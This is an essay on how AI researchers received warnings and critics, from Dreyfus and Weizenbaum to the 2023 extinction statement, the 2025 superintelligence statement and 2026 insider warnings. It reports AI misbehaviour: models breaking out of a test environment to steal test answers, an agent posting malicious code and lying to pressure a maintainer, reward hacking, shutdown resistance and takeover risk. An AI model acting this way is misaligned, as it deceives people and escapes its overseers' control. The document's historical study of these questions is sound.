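This time Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed. Hinton, who had left Google a few weeks earlier, signed with Bengio, Russell and Barto. Eric Horvitz, who had set up the 2008 panel partly in response to popular fears about intelligent machines, also signed, as did Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the standard textbook. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Meta's leaders had not signed.

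People with very different views could support the statement. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both call it a priority, and neither had to say whether they wanted more research or an international treaty. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, explained that a long list of proposed remedies would have diluted the message. The pause letter, by contrast, had required its signers to agree, at least on paper, about what to stop, for how long and what governments should do if companies refused.

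Signing the extinction statement also required less of a company than signing the pause letter. A chief executive could sign the statement and point to the company's safety researchers as evidence of taking it seriously. Signing the letter would have meant promising to delay the next large model while competitors might be training theirs. The additional signatures in May therefore don't show that the company heads had become more worried since March. They may have been just as worried in March but opposed to a pause.

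The centre wanted the statement to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the risk seriously. A researcher who is privately worried may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, but will find it easier to speak after seeing that Hinton and the head of the laboratory have signed, and knowing that everyone else has seen it too. Weizenbaum's colleagues had thanked him for saying what they had never said publicly. A statement like this might have helped them speak, although it would have given them no guidance on what to refuse to do.

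### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute called for a halt again on 22 October 2025. Its new statement asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that developers would do it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". At 30 words, it was nearly as short as the 2023 extinction statement, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had signed that one, did not sign it. This suggests that brevity was not what had attracted them to the earlier statement.

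Many other people signed. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signers on the first day, and the institute now lists over 134,000. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), named Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak among them, along with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama; the evangelical leader Walter Kim; and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The request for a halt attracted a large and varied group but lost the support of the people who would have had to carry it out.

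The signers described the request differently. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures from developers who thought the technology might cause human extinction. Another signer wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal call for a global ban. In practice, both versions would start by prohibiting anyone from building superintelligence until the conditions were met. Russell's version resembles the rules for new medicines, which require the maker to show that a drug is safe before selling it.

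The statement did not say who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or whether public approval meant a poll, an election or something else. A drug company, by contrast, knows which tests it has to pass. The institute defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, but a laboratory that improves its models gradually may not know which one will meet that definition. A government that wanted to adopt the prohibition would have to settle these questions first. A 30-word statement could reasonably omit such details, but a company head could also reasonably decline to sign without seeing them.

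The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. This result supports the statement well. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. According to the announcement, only 5% supported the current unregulated development, but a person can want regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence first. In 2016 Oren Etzioni had similarly overstated a survey's findings to argue that experts were not worried.

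*AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, a post on a discussion forum, pointed out that Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had all spoken of wanting to slow down or have more time, and argued that they should therefore sign. The challenge was fair, because a company head who says "I would stop if the others did" has less reason to refuse a rule that would make the others stop. They could still have answered that they wanted a slower pace rather than a prohibition, or that they did not trust every government to obey one.

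### Present harms

Some of the sharpest criticism of the pause letter came from researchers whose work it cited. Its first footnote cited first *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. (Margaret Mitchell, who used the pseudonym "Shmitchell" on the paper, is not Melanie Mitchell, Hofstadter's former student.) *Stochastic Parrots* argued that large language models absorb prejudices from their training text and produce fluent sentences that readers mistake for understanding. Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs at Google amid a dispute over the paper.

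On 31 March 2023 the four replied that the letter drew attention to imaginary future minds and away from what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking other people's data, producing a flood of synthetic text and pictures, and concentrating power in a few hands. They thought that calling the systems powerful minds made the products sound more impressive and the companies seem less responsible. They wanted laws requiring companies to document their training data and answer for the results. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as ways to label synthetic media, which they had recommended themselves.

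This reply's warning about how people interpret fluent text resembles Weizenbaum's worry about ELIZA. But he had set no limit on machine intelligence, so an argument that present machines understand nothing would not have been enough for him.

The signers answered that people can attend to both kinds of harm. The letter had included questions about propaganda and lost jobs, and several of Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees worried mainly about the same harms as Gebru and her co-authors. When he released the extinction statement, Hendrycks said that governments had to confront the risk to human existence while dealing with misuse, misinformation and other immediate problems.

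The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this disagreement in 2025, in online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more. This counts against the idea that warnings about extinction distract the public. Gebru and her co-authors could still be right that the warnings distract legislators, who have limited time, or foundations, which have limited money.

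Many academics also gave priority to present harms without dismissing the other concern. Fortune (2025) reported that the German AI researcher Kristian Kersting understood the fears but was far more concerned about discrimination by existing systems. He thought computers would take a long time to match human intelligence, if they ever did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge suggested that people who expect a lot from current methods are more likely to join the companies that use them. That might explain why academics and company researchers so often disagree about the future, though it doesn't show which group is right.

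### Overstated dangers and the professional bodies

LeCun and Andrew Ng argued that the danger was exaggerated. They held an online discussion in April 2023 to explain why they opposed the pause. Ng thought only governments could enforce a pause, and that halting a technology they did not understand would be terrible policy. LeCun accepted regulation of products but not of research. He compared the call for a pause to asking for safe jet airliners before anyone had invented the jet engine.

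The institute replied that the pause covered only a few very large projects, so most researchers could have continued. That answers part of the criticism, but not Ng's point about enforcement. LeCun's comparison is persuasive about a machine that is still far off, but less so about one that companies are already training. Engineers also test jet engines on a stand before putting passengers on board, whereas OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public within hours of announcing it.

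Ng answered the extinction statement by naming other threats, such as the next pandemic, climate change and an asteroid, and said AI would be a key part of the solution. It may be, but a technology can help prevent one disaster and cause another. The signatories had also mentioned pandemics in the same sentence as AI.

LeCun, who led AI research at Meta until late 2025, was blunter. The Future of Life Institute (2025) quoted him calling the concern about existential risk "complete B.S." and saying that researchers needed the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before they worried about superintelligence. He meant that language models lack a cat's grasp of the physical world and its ability to plan. Since then, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These proofs do not show that the systems have a cat's abilities, but they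 do suggest that a machine can surpass people at valuable mental work without first matching a cat at everything else. Researchers who relied on LeCun's test would overlook any danger that such a machine posed.

LeCun had a better argument about motives. He thinks that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build machines whose goals keep them subordinate. Hinton agrees with the first claim. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton called "being intelligent and wanting what we want" two very different things, and saw this as the difficulty. He and LeCun disagree about whether engineers can give a machine the right goals reliably enough, which is much closer to a technical question than the argument about cats.

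Professional bodies were more cautious than either side. On 5 April 2023, 19 current and former leaders of AAAI published a letter that listed AI's benefits alongside concerns such as errors, bias and threats to privacy. They asked for more research and cooperation and did not support a pause. Horvitz signed this letter and, eight weeks later, the extinction statement. The two positions were consistent, since neither text included a call to stop AI development.

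BCS, the British professional body for computing, opposed the warnings more openly. In July 2023 it published a letter, signed by more than 1,300 people, arguing that AI was a force for good and not an existential threat. BCS wanted professional standards for the people who build AI. Such standards would help prevent careless work, but they depend on engineers knowing how to make a system safe, and Hinton and Bengio doubted that anyone did.

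A survey in AAAI's March 2025 report came closest to measuring opinion on a halt. About 70% of respondents opposed a halt to research on human-level AI that would last until people could fully control it. This is good evidence that most of them would have rejected the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute called for seven months later, but it doesn't show that they thought the danger was small. They could have opposed a halt because full control seemed impossible, or because they expected other countries to continue.

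### The Pope's letter and Anthropic's answer

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or papal teaching document, about AI. It is 42,300 words long (Metz, 2026, *At the epicenter of AI, Pope Leo’s warnings are dismissed*). According to Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026), in *Pope Leo called AI an ‘instrument of domination, exclusion and death’*, he wrote that it was "not permissible" to entrust irreversible, lethal decisions to AI. He asked developers and politicians to slow down and reflect, and called for legal limits and independent oversight of companies. He did not think a more moral AI would be enough if a few people decided its morality.

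The rule about lethal decisions is the kind Weizenbaum wanted, because it names something machines should not do, however capable they become. Weizenbaum had found it hard to give a reason for such a rule. The Pope could draw on Catholic teaching about human dignity, which already gave his readers a reason not to treat people as means to an end. Someone who does not accept that teaching needs another reason, such as that nobody can hold a machine responsible for a death.

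Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation and welcomed the criticism. He said that incentives would always influence AI companies, however sincerely their staff wanted to do right, and that anyone who thought AI was best left to computer scientists like him was "mistaken" (Fortune, 2026). He asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". Unlike John McCarthy, who had attributed Weizenbaum's warning to Weizenbaum's politics, Olah explained why people in his own position might be biased.

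But Olah (2026) promised nothing specific. He described a conviction he had found across different traditions, that "if this technology is coming, it must go well". Most people could accept that sentence, including those who hope the technology won't come. It doesn't address the Pope's request to slow down. A company that invites criticism can also choose which criticisms to act on, and the Pope demanded outside regulation to remove that choice.

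Metz reported that AI enthusiasts in San Francisco were dismissive. The computer scientist Cal Newport raised a different objection in *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*. He was surprised that a summary of the encyclical presented the mass loss of jobs as a settled fact. He thought technology leaders, some of whom were now calling for calm, had spread more fear than they realised while "cosplaying as solemn x-risk sages".

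### Warnings from inside the laboratories

By the summer of 2026 most of the new warnings came from people who built the systems. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

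The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing the most advanced AI development if that became necessary. They worried that AI systems would design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, listed Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names a few days later.

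Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. The statement still went further than the one of May 2023, because it asked a particular government for a particular thing. It also addressed a weakness of the pause letter, which had demanded a verifiable pause when nobody had a good way to verify one. Work on verification tools could make a later halt much easier to agree on. It could also give companies something to do in the meantime without slowing down, and the statement did not name any event that should trigger the tools' use.

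Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Hours earlier, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, had written that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

In the backlash that followed, people on social media accused those who warned about AI of running a paid campaign for left-wing causes or for the benefit of the large AI companies. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting these attacks for their own reasons. Johnston also had a stake in the dispute, having founded a group that monitors AI companies. He conceded that well-funded organisations were trying to spread the message about AI risk and deserved scepticism. Readers have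 reason to know who funds a campaign, but the funding doesn't show whether Coxon was right about the laboratory he had just left.

### Christiano at the Hinton Lectures

In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method of training AI from human preferences, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company. He said at the time that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level (Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

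He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9, 10 and 11 November. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) records that he began with what he called his most important sentence, that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems with their own goals would "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought many people might well die. If companies continued as fast as possible, he put the chance at "something like a coin flip".

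Christiano argued partly from a weakness in his own method, which trains a model by rewarding answers that people rate highly. The model may learn to get high ratings instead of learning to help. He described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a public software project. When the project's maintainer got in its way, the agent lied and invented a user to put pressure on him. The institute had switched off some safeguards for the test and reported no lasting harm. The case is some distance from a takeover, but it is worrying because it shows that a model can deceive people to finish a task when nobody has asked it to.

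A week later Christiano gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel some shorter-term figures. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he thought the risk of AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and considerably higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three unless the industry slowed. These figures are compatible with the coin flip, which covered three years and assumed the fastest development. They are one well-informed person's judgments and nobody can calculate them from data, but few people would accept even a fifth of the risk he estimates in any other industry.

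The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) lists the people who discussed the lectures with him on stage, including Colin Raffel, an AI researcher at the University of Toronto and Hugging Face, and executives from the insurer Manulife and the telephone company Telus, which both sponsored the event. LeCun, Ng and Gebru were not on the programme. Like Hofstadter's symposium at Stanford, the event included less opposition than the subject deserved.

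Unlike Hofstadter, Christiano made a specific request. He told Patel that laboratories should stop improving their training algorithms "right now" until they could protect those algorithms from theft, which might take six to twelve months. He said unsophisticated intruders had recently broken into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a laboratory slowed down to make its models safer, a rival that had stolen its methods could keep going. This argument gives people who care mainly about national security a reason to support a pause, which they had usually been told would help China.

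He spoke as a private citizen, not for the board, and admitted that few people shared his view. He also said that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. Their agreement would be a large step, but Google, Meta and the Chinese laboratories would have to decide whether to join, and Kuipers had explained in 2023 why they might not.

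## Did it matter who spoke, and in what terms?

AI researchers had told many earlier critics that they did not understand what they were criticizing. They could not credibly say this to Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the training method he warned about in Toronto. In the earlier disputes, researchers may have reacted to who was speaking, ignoring outsiders and punishing colleagues who dissented, or they may have considered the arguments and found them weak or of no use to their work.

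The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is a good test case because he had never worked in AI and mainly argued that it would fail. Researchers could therefore check much of what he wrote against what programs later did.

### A philosopher at MIT

Brey (2001) recounts that when Dreyfus was teaching theories of knowledge and perception at MIT, his students told him that the computer had made those theories obsolete. In August 1964 he gave a talk at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and RAND published a paper based on it the following year.

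In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) surveyed research on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In each area he found early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Programmers had quickly built mechanical dictionaries, for example, but after ten years and about $16 million of government money no program translated well. He relied partly on specialists such as Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation and had already written that researchers had solved the simplest problems first and that the remaining ones were "very hard indeed".

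Dreyfus thought the difficulties had a common cause. A good chess player is dimly aware of the whole board and notices that one part looks promising, without examining every piece in turn. Dreyfus called this ability "fringe consciousness". People also pick out what is essential in a problem, and they tolerate ambiguity, as in a sentence that could mean several things. Dreyfus argued that digital computers, which work through definite steps, could do none of this, so significant progress in chess or translation would need "computers of an entirely different sort".

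His tone was scornful. He compared AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold. He accused Herbert Simon and his colleagues of keeping silent while their chess program lost its few games, one of them to a ten-year-old beginner. His request was milder. He wanted people and computers to cooperate, with a chess player finding the promising part of the board and the computer counting out the moves.

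### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician in MIT's AI group, answered Dreyfus at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He said that he was not disputing Dreyfus's conclusions, and that his maiden Aunt Agatha believed them just as firmly. He was annoyed that people praised Dreyfus's papers because they liked the conclusions and did not care how Dreyfus had reached them.

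Several of Papert's objections were good. Dreyfus had put checkers among the games a computer could calculate and chess among those it could not. Papert replied that the same difficulty arises in both. If a player has about 7 legal moves at each turn in checkers and 30 in chess, a program that looks six moves ahead must consider about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. Chess is much harder, but no computer could follow every sequence to the end of either game. The difference in size is therefore no reason to expect success in one and permanent failure in the other.

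Papert also pointed out that Dreyfus demanded more of machines than of people. Dreyfus had argued that a program for picking winning horses would have to leave out some facts, such as a quarrel between the jockey and the owner, and so would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that people also leave out facts and lose money at the races.

Dreyfus's most serious mistake was to infer from the failure of one method that no method would work. In *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, an essay for teachers that sides with Papert, Stager and Martinez explain that Papert separated limits that mathematicians have proved for every computer from limits that only reflect what people know so far. Decades later, Dreyfus was still confusing the two kinds of limit. McCorduck recalls in her memoir that he telephoned a radio programme to point out that the best car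 in a race for driverless vehicles had covered only 7.4 miles of a 142-mile course. Several cars finished the following year.

Papert was less convincing when he denied that AI had stagnated. He compared it with aviation, where the specialists working on supersonic airliners could not have built a whole aircraft themselves, and he took the growth of specialised problems as a sign of maturity. But specialists can also spend years on a method that fails, and machine translation was in trouble, as people had told Papert. He answered that it was dangerous to excuse careless argument. That is true, but a government agency deciding whether to spend another $16 million also needs to know whether the argument's conclusion is correct.

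Papert also arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and it beat him easily. A newsletter printed the game alongside Dreyfus's remark that no program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the present, and he was right about that sentence. But he had also predicted that significant progress would require a new kind of computer. Papert pointed out that if Greenblatt's program was significant progress, Dreyfus had been wrong, and if it was not, Dreyfus had never explained what would count as significant.

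### Lunch with Dreyfus

Papert's memo shows that the field did not simply ignore Dreyfus, but his treatment at MIT had little to do with technical points such as checkers. Dreyfus recalled that his colleagues in AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum rejected Dreyfus's views but made a point of eating with him in public, because he thought the others were behaving childishly. Simon resented the RAND name on what he called "that garbage", so he was objecting partly to the standing it gave a philosopher.

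The refusal to eat with Dreyfus is the best evidence that practitioners judged the critic rather than the argument, because a bad argument is no reason to refuse to eat with someone. But Dreyfus had accused named people of misleading the public, and people tend to avoid anyone who does that, whatever his profession. Some technical people also admired the paper. Anthony Oettinger, who had produced the first mechanical dictionary for translation, called its analysis penetrating.

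Later researchers came to accept part of Dreyfus's argument. Daniel Crevier wrote in his 1993 history that AI researchers no longer assumed the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information. Crevier thought they might have acted on Dreyfus's suggestions much earlier if he had been less aggressive. By then Dreyfus felt he had won, and in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) he presented his old book as a view of a bygone period, no longer as one side of a live controversy.

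Dreyfus was half right. Today's neural networks learn to translate and to recognise faces from examples, without anyone writing down the rules, which fits his criticism of the early programs. But they run on digital computers, which he had said could not do these things. Papert therefore had good reason to reject that argument. Researchers had less reason to ignore what Dreyfus wrote about skill, but his tone made it easier to ignore.

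The quarrel also affected how people remembered him. McCorduck wrote in 2019 that Dreyfus could never admit to being wrong, but her journal for July 1976, which she quotes a few pages earlier, records him answering her questions with "Yes, that's weak" and "No, I don't have an answer for that". Admirers who believe Dreyfus because MIT shunned him are judging the messenger too. Stager and Martinez describe a recent revival in which people pass around the lunch story as proof that he was a persecuted prophet.

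### What critics had to bring

In the late 1980s, John McCarthy reviewed *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays by philosophers and social scientists. He asked outside critics to read current papers and to name the easiest task they thought computers could not do. He said that if they wanted to show that something was impossible, they should prove a theorem.

McCarthy did not dismiss every contributor from outside the field. He was scathing about the philosopher S. G. Shanker, who cited none of the previous thirty years of technical work on AI in his 124 notes. But he praised the examples of the sociologist Harry Collins. In one of them, a cricket team had accidentally fielded an extra man, and nobody noticed until much later. The rule book did not cover this, so the umpire had to find a solution that players and spectators would accept as fair. Collins doubted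 that a machine could do this. McCarthy disagreed, but he wrote that AI had to take such examples as challenges, and he began listing what a program would need to know.

McCarthy's terms are fair for criticism about feasibility, but a moral warning like Weizenbaum's cannot meet them. It concerns what computers ought to do, and proving a theorem cannot settle a question such as whether a hospital should offer machine psychotherapy.

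### Agre's working program

Philip Agre met a similar demand from inside the field. He earned his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988 and described the experience in an essay published in 1997. As a student he had filled notebooks with details of his own routines, such as how the cutlery slid towards the waste disposal unit when he washed the dishes. He concluded that people mostly respond to what is in front of them. AI programs of the time, by contrast, usually worked out a complete plan before acting.

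Agre read Dreyfus and the philosopher Martin Heidegger to find words for this difference, and tried to explain it to his colleagues. They told him that if his alternative was so good, he should use it to write better programs, and then everybody would believe him. He often heard that researchers should not criticise one another's work at all, and that the only acceptable argument was "my system performs better than your system on problem X".

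Agre and a fellow student, David Chapman, took up the challenge. With some help from Agre, Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game by reacting to the scene from moment to moment. Other researchers cited their 1987 paper widely, and programs that reacted in this way became an established approach. Agre suspected that this success was partly luck, because the US military had just become interested in robots that could act on their own in battle.

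AI researchers listened to Agre because of Pengi, but he did not think the program got his criticism across. They used the word "planning" precisely in their code and very loosely in conversation, so they could call almost anything orderly that Pengi did a form of planning and conclude that there was nothing new in it. Agre admitted they were partly right. Pengi used a view of its world from directly above, as older programs had, so its design kept some of the confusions he had wanted to escape.

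Agre came to want what he called a critical technical practice. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, explains that this practice treats AI as philosophy in mathematical form as well as engineering, so researchers would examine the metaphors and assumptions behind their programs. Agre also thought that a place for this kind of criticism would make moral discussion more legitimate. This seems right, since a field that accepts only working systems as results has nowhere to publish an argument against building a system.

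Agre's story does not support the idea that the field punished dissenters. A foundation that existed to support military research paid for his first five years of graduate study, and he spent many months of that time reading philosophy and literary theory. He wrote that MIT gave students great freedom once it had decided they were clever. He also thought he had caused much of the bad feeling by forcing Heidegger on people who did not want to hear about him. He left for the social sciences because he felt he had nothing more to say through computer programs.

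### Winograd's change of subject

Terry Winograd had much higher standing when he turned against his earlier approach. The computer program he wrote for his doctorate at MIT followed typed English instructions to move blocks around in a simulated world, and The Outline reports that it made him a star. During the 1970s he began to doubt that anyone could capture thought in formal symbols. Dreyfus's work influenced him, as did Fernando Flores, a Chilean political philosopher with whom he published *Understanding Computers and Cognition* in 1986. Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, describes the book as a sharp critique of a field that had few results to show after thirty years.

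Winograd had come to think that conversation works because the listener is intelligent. Computers were not, so he wanted people to have better ways of communicating with them than ordinary language. He built up Stanford's group in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and taught at the university for 40 years. He was also national president of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility from 1987 to 1990.

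AI researchers treated Winograd far better than the critic they had shunned at lunch. He had written a famous AI program, so nobody could dismiss him as an amateur. He also gave students and colleagues something to build. His new subject resembled the cooperation between people and computers that Dreyfus had recommended in 1965. However, Winograd pursued it in another field, so AI researchers who disagreed with him could leave him alone.

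Agre and Winograd even applied the usual test to each other, each arguing in published exchanges that the other's technical ideas were less new than they sounded. Agre thought both were right and that this did not make either project worse.

### Who gets to criticise a field?

Boundary-work in AI began when McCarthy named the field. In his review he recalled inventing the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics, because he did not want to have to accept Norbert Wiener as a guru or argue with him. His stated objection was technical, that cybernetics concentrated too much on feedback in analog devices. But the new name also made it easier to treat Wiener, who was already warning about the misuse of machines, as someone from another subject.

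Researchers used different criteria to decide which critics counted as insiders. Papert treated Dreyfus as an outsider on the grounds that he didn't understand programs. Winograd became an outsider when he changed what he worked on. Agre remained an insider for years, though he found that his colleagues accepted his program as AI but not the philosophy that had led to it.

A field needs some boundary of this kind, because nobody has time to answer every critic, and people who have read the technical papers make fewer mistakes about them. But technical skill is a poor guide to who understands a machine's effects. A psychiatric nurse who can't write code may know a great deal about what therapy by computer would do to patients.

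Humanities scholars defend the boundaries of their field too. McCorduck taught English at the University of Pittsburgh while writing her history of AI. When she applied for tenure in 1978, her department supported her by only two to one, and she heard that some colleagues thought she had "sold out to the machines". She suspected other reasons as well, including her feminism and an article calling the humanities demoralised.

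### Comparing the cases

The table sets these critics beside Weizenbaum and two of the people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

| Speaker | Standing in AI | Tone | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965 | None | Scornful | Have people and computers cooperate | Detailed rebuttal and personal hostility |
| Weizenbaum, 1976 | MIT professor who wrote ELIZA | Accusing | Refuse certain projects | Hostile reviews, some private agreement |
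| Winograd, 1986 | Author of a famous program | Sharp but scholarly | Design computers around the people who use them | A new career in a neighbouring field |
| Agre, 1987 to 1997 | Recent graduate of a leading laboratory | Combative, later conciliatory | Examine the field's assumptions | Wide use of his program, less of his philosophy |
| Hinton and Bengio, 2023 | Pioneers of neural networks | Grave and brief | Make extinction risk a global priority | Support from company heads, rejection by some peers |

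The hostility matches the critics' tone better than their standing in the field. Dreyfus and Weizenbaum both accused researchers of serious faults and received personal attacks in return, although Weizenbaum was an insider. McCarthy attributed Weizenbaum's warning to his politics, a response he could have made to any critic. What critics asked for seems to have affected what researchers did next. Researchers took up ideas that gave them something to build, such as programs that react without a plan, more readily than requests not to build something.

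High standing helps a critic get attention but does not guarantee agreement. Yann LeCun shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio, yet he rejected their warning. Douglas Hofstadter's admirers passed around his criticisms of language models but took little notice of his fear of AI.

These comparisons are only suggestive, because the speakers' standing, the date and the ability of machines all changed together. Hinton and Bengio had more standing in AI than Dreyfus, but they also spoke after millions of people had used ChatGPT. Dreyfus wrote when a child could beat a chess program. Nobody of Hinton's standing gave the same warning in 1965, and five cases cannot show how researchers would have received it.

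An experiment could separate these influences for practitioners today. Several hundred of them would read a short warning, and the experimenters would randomly vary the name on it, its tone (polite or scornful) and its request (to refuse some work or to solve a technical problem). To avoid deceiving anyone, they could have a philosopher, a company researcher and a famous computer scientist all approve every version, then show each reader only one of their names. Ideally, they would measure whether readers gave up time or money, for instance by spending an afternoon examining the problem, because ticking a box to agree is easy. The 2025 experiments by Hoes and Gilardi addressed a different question, how reading about different dangers affected members of the public.

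Archives may help show what researchers thought in 1965 or 1976, which no experiment can recover. McCarthy recommended that historians of AI look at old grant proposals, the memos in which agencies explained their decisions, and referees' reports on papers. Reports on papers by Agre, Winograd and less famous critics would show which objections referees raised in private. If referees condemned faults in an outsider's paper that they excused in a colleague's, that would be good evidence that they were judging the writer.

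## Did arguments or new machines change researchers' minds?

Most of the arguments that alarmed AI researchers in 2023 were old. In 1960 Norbert Wiener had described machines that faithfully carry out a badly stated purpose, and in 2014 Nick Bostrom explained why a capable machine might stop people from switching it off. One view is that researchers ignored these arguments until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the machines themselves frightened them. Another is that the arguments had been persuading people for years, and ChatGPT only prompted them to say so.

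If arguments changed researchers' minds, concern should have grown gradually as books, grants and conferences spread them, and researchers who encountered the arguments for the first time should often have found them convincing. If new machines changed their minds, concern should have jumped after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

### Ninety-seven conversations before ChatGPT

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The other five were informally recommended experts.

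Gates asked the researchers about two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them. The researchers were fairly evenly split on both.

Those who rejected the argument about intentions often said that engineers would solve such problems in the normal course of developing AI, or would catch them in testing before release. Some pointed out that people also fail to do what others want. The most common replies to the argument about shutdown were that nobody would give a system an objective that made it resist, and that people or other AI systems would be watching it.

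The reply about objectives doesn't address Bostrom's point that a machine can have a reason to stay switched on even if its objective never mentions survival. The reply about testing is better, because engineers do find many faults that way, but it holds only if a system behaves the same after the test as during it.

Many of the researchers also thought AI with general abilities was far off. Three quarters said at some point that humanity would eventually build it, but only about a third of these expected it within 50 years. Another 22% said it would never happen, most often because they could not see how current progress would lead to it. Researchers who accepted either argument were quite likely to expect general AI, but not all who expected it accepted the arguments.

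Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. This is the best evidence that argument alone can change researchers' minds, because ChatGPT did not yet exist. But people tend to be polite to someone who has listened to them at length, and a lasting effect may not mean greater worry. Gates also had no comparison group of researchers who weren't interviewed.

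The arguments had less effect on what people wanted to study. Of the 55 who answered a question about working on alignment (making AI systems do what people want), 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 first needed to learn more, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive. Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments, so the interested share of all 97 was probably lower.

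### The same question in 2016, 2022 and 2023

Oren Etzioni asked researchers only for a date in his 2016 survey. The research group AI Impacts has since asked far more researchers to estimate how likely the danger is. It asked participants to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants then assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

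The table combines results from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The date is the year by which researchers, taken together, gave such machines a 50% chance of existing.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Even chance by | "Extremely bad", median | "Extremely bad", mean |
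|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% | 9% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% | 9% |

The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, almost four months before ChatGPT was released. The 2023 survey ran in October, after the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and the statement on extinction. Between the two surveys, researchers moved their forecast date 13 years earlier, compared with only one year over the previous six years. New machines were almost certainly a major reason for the change.

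Even so, the researchers did not revise their forecasts enough. According to an earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), the researchers expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Within about three years, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

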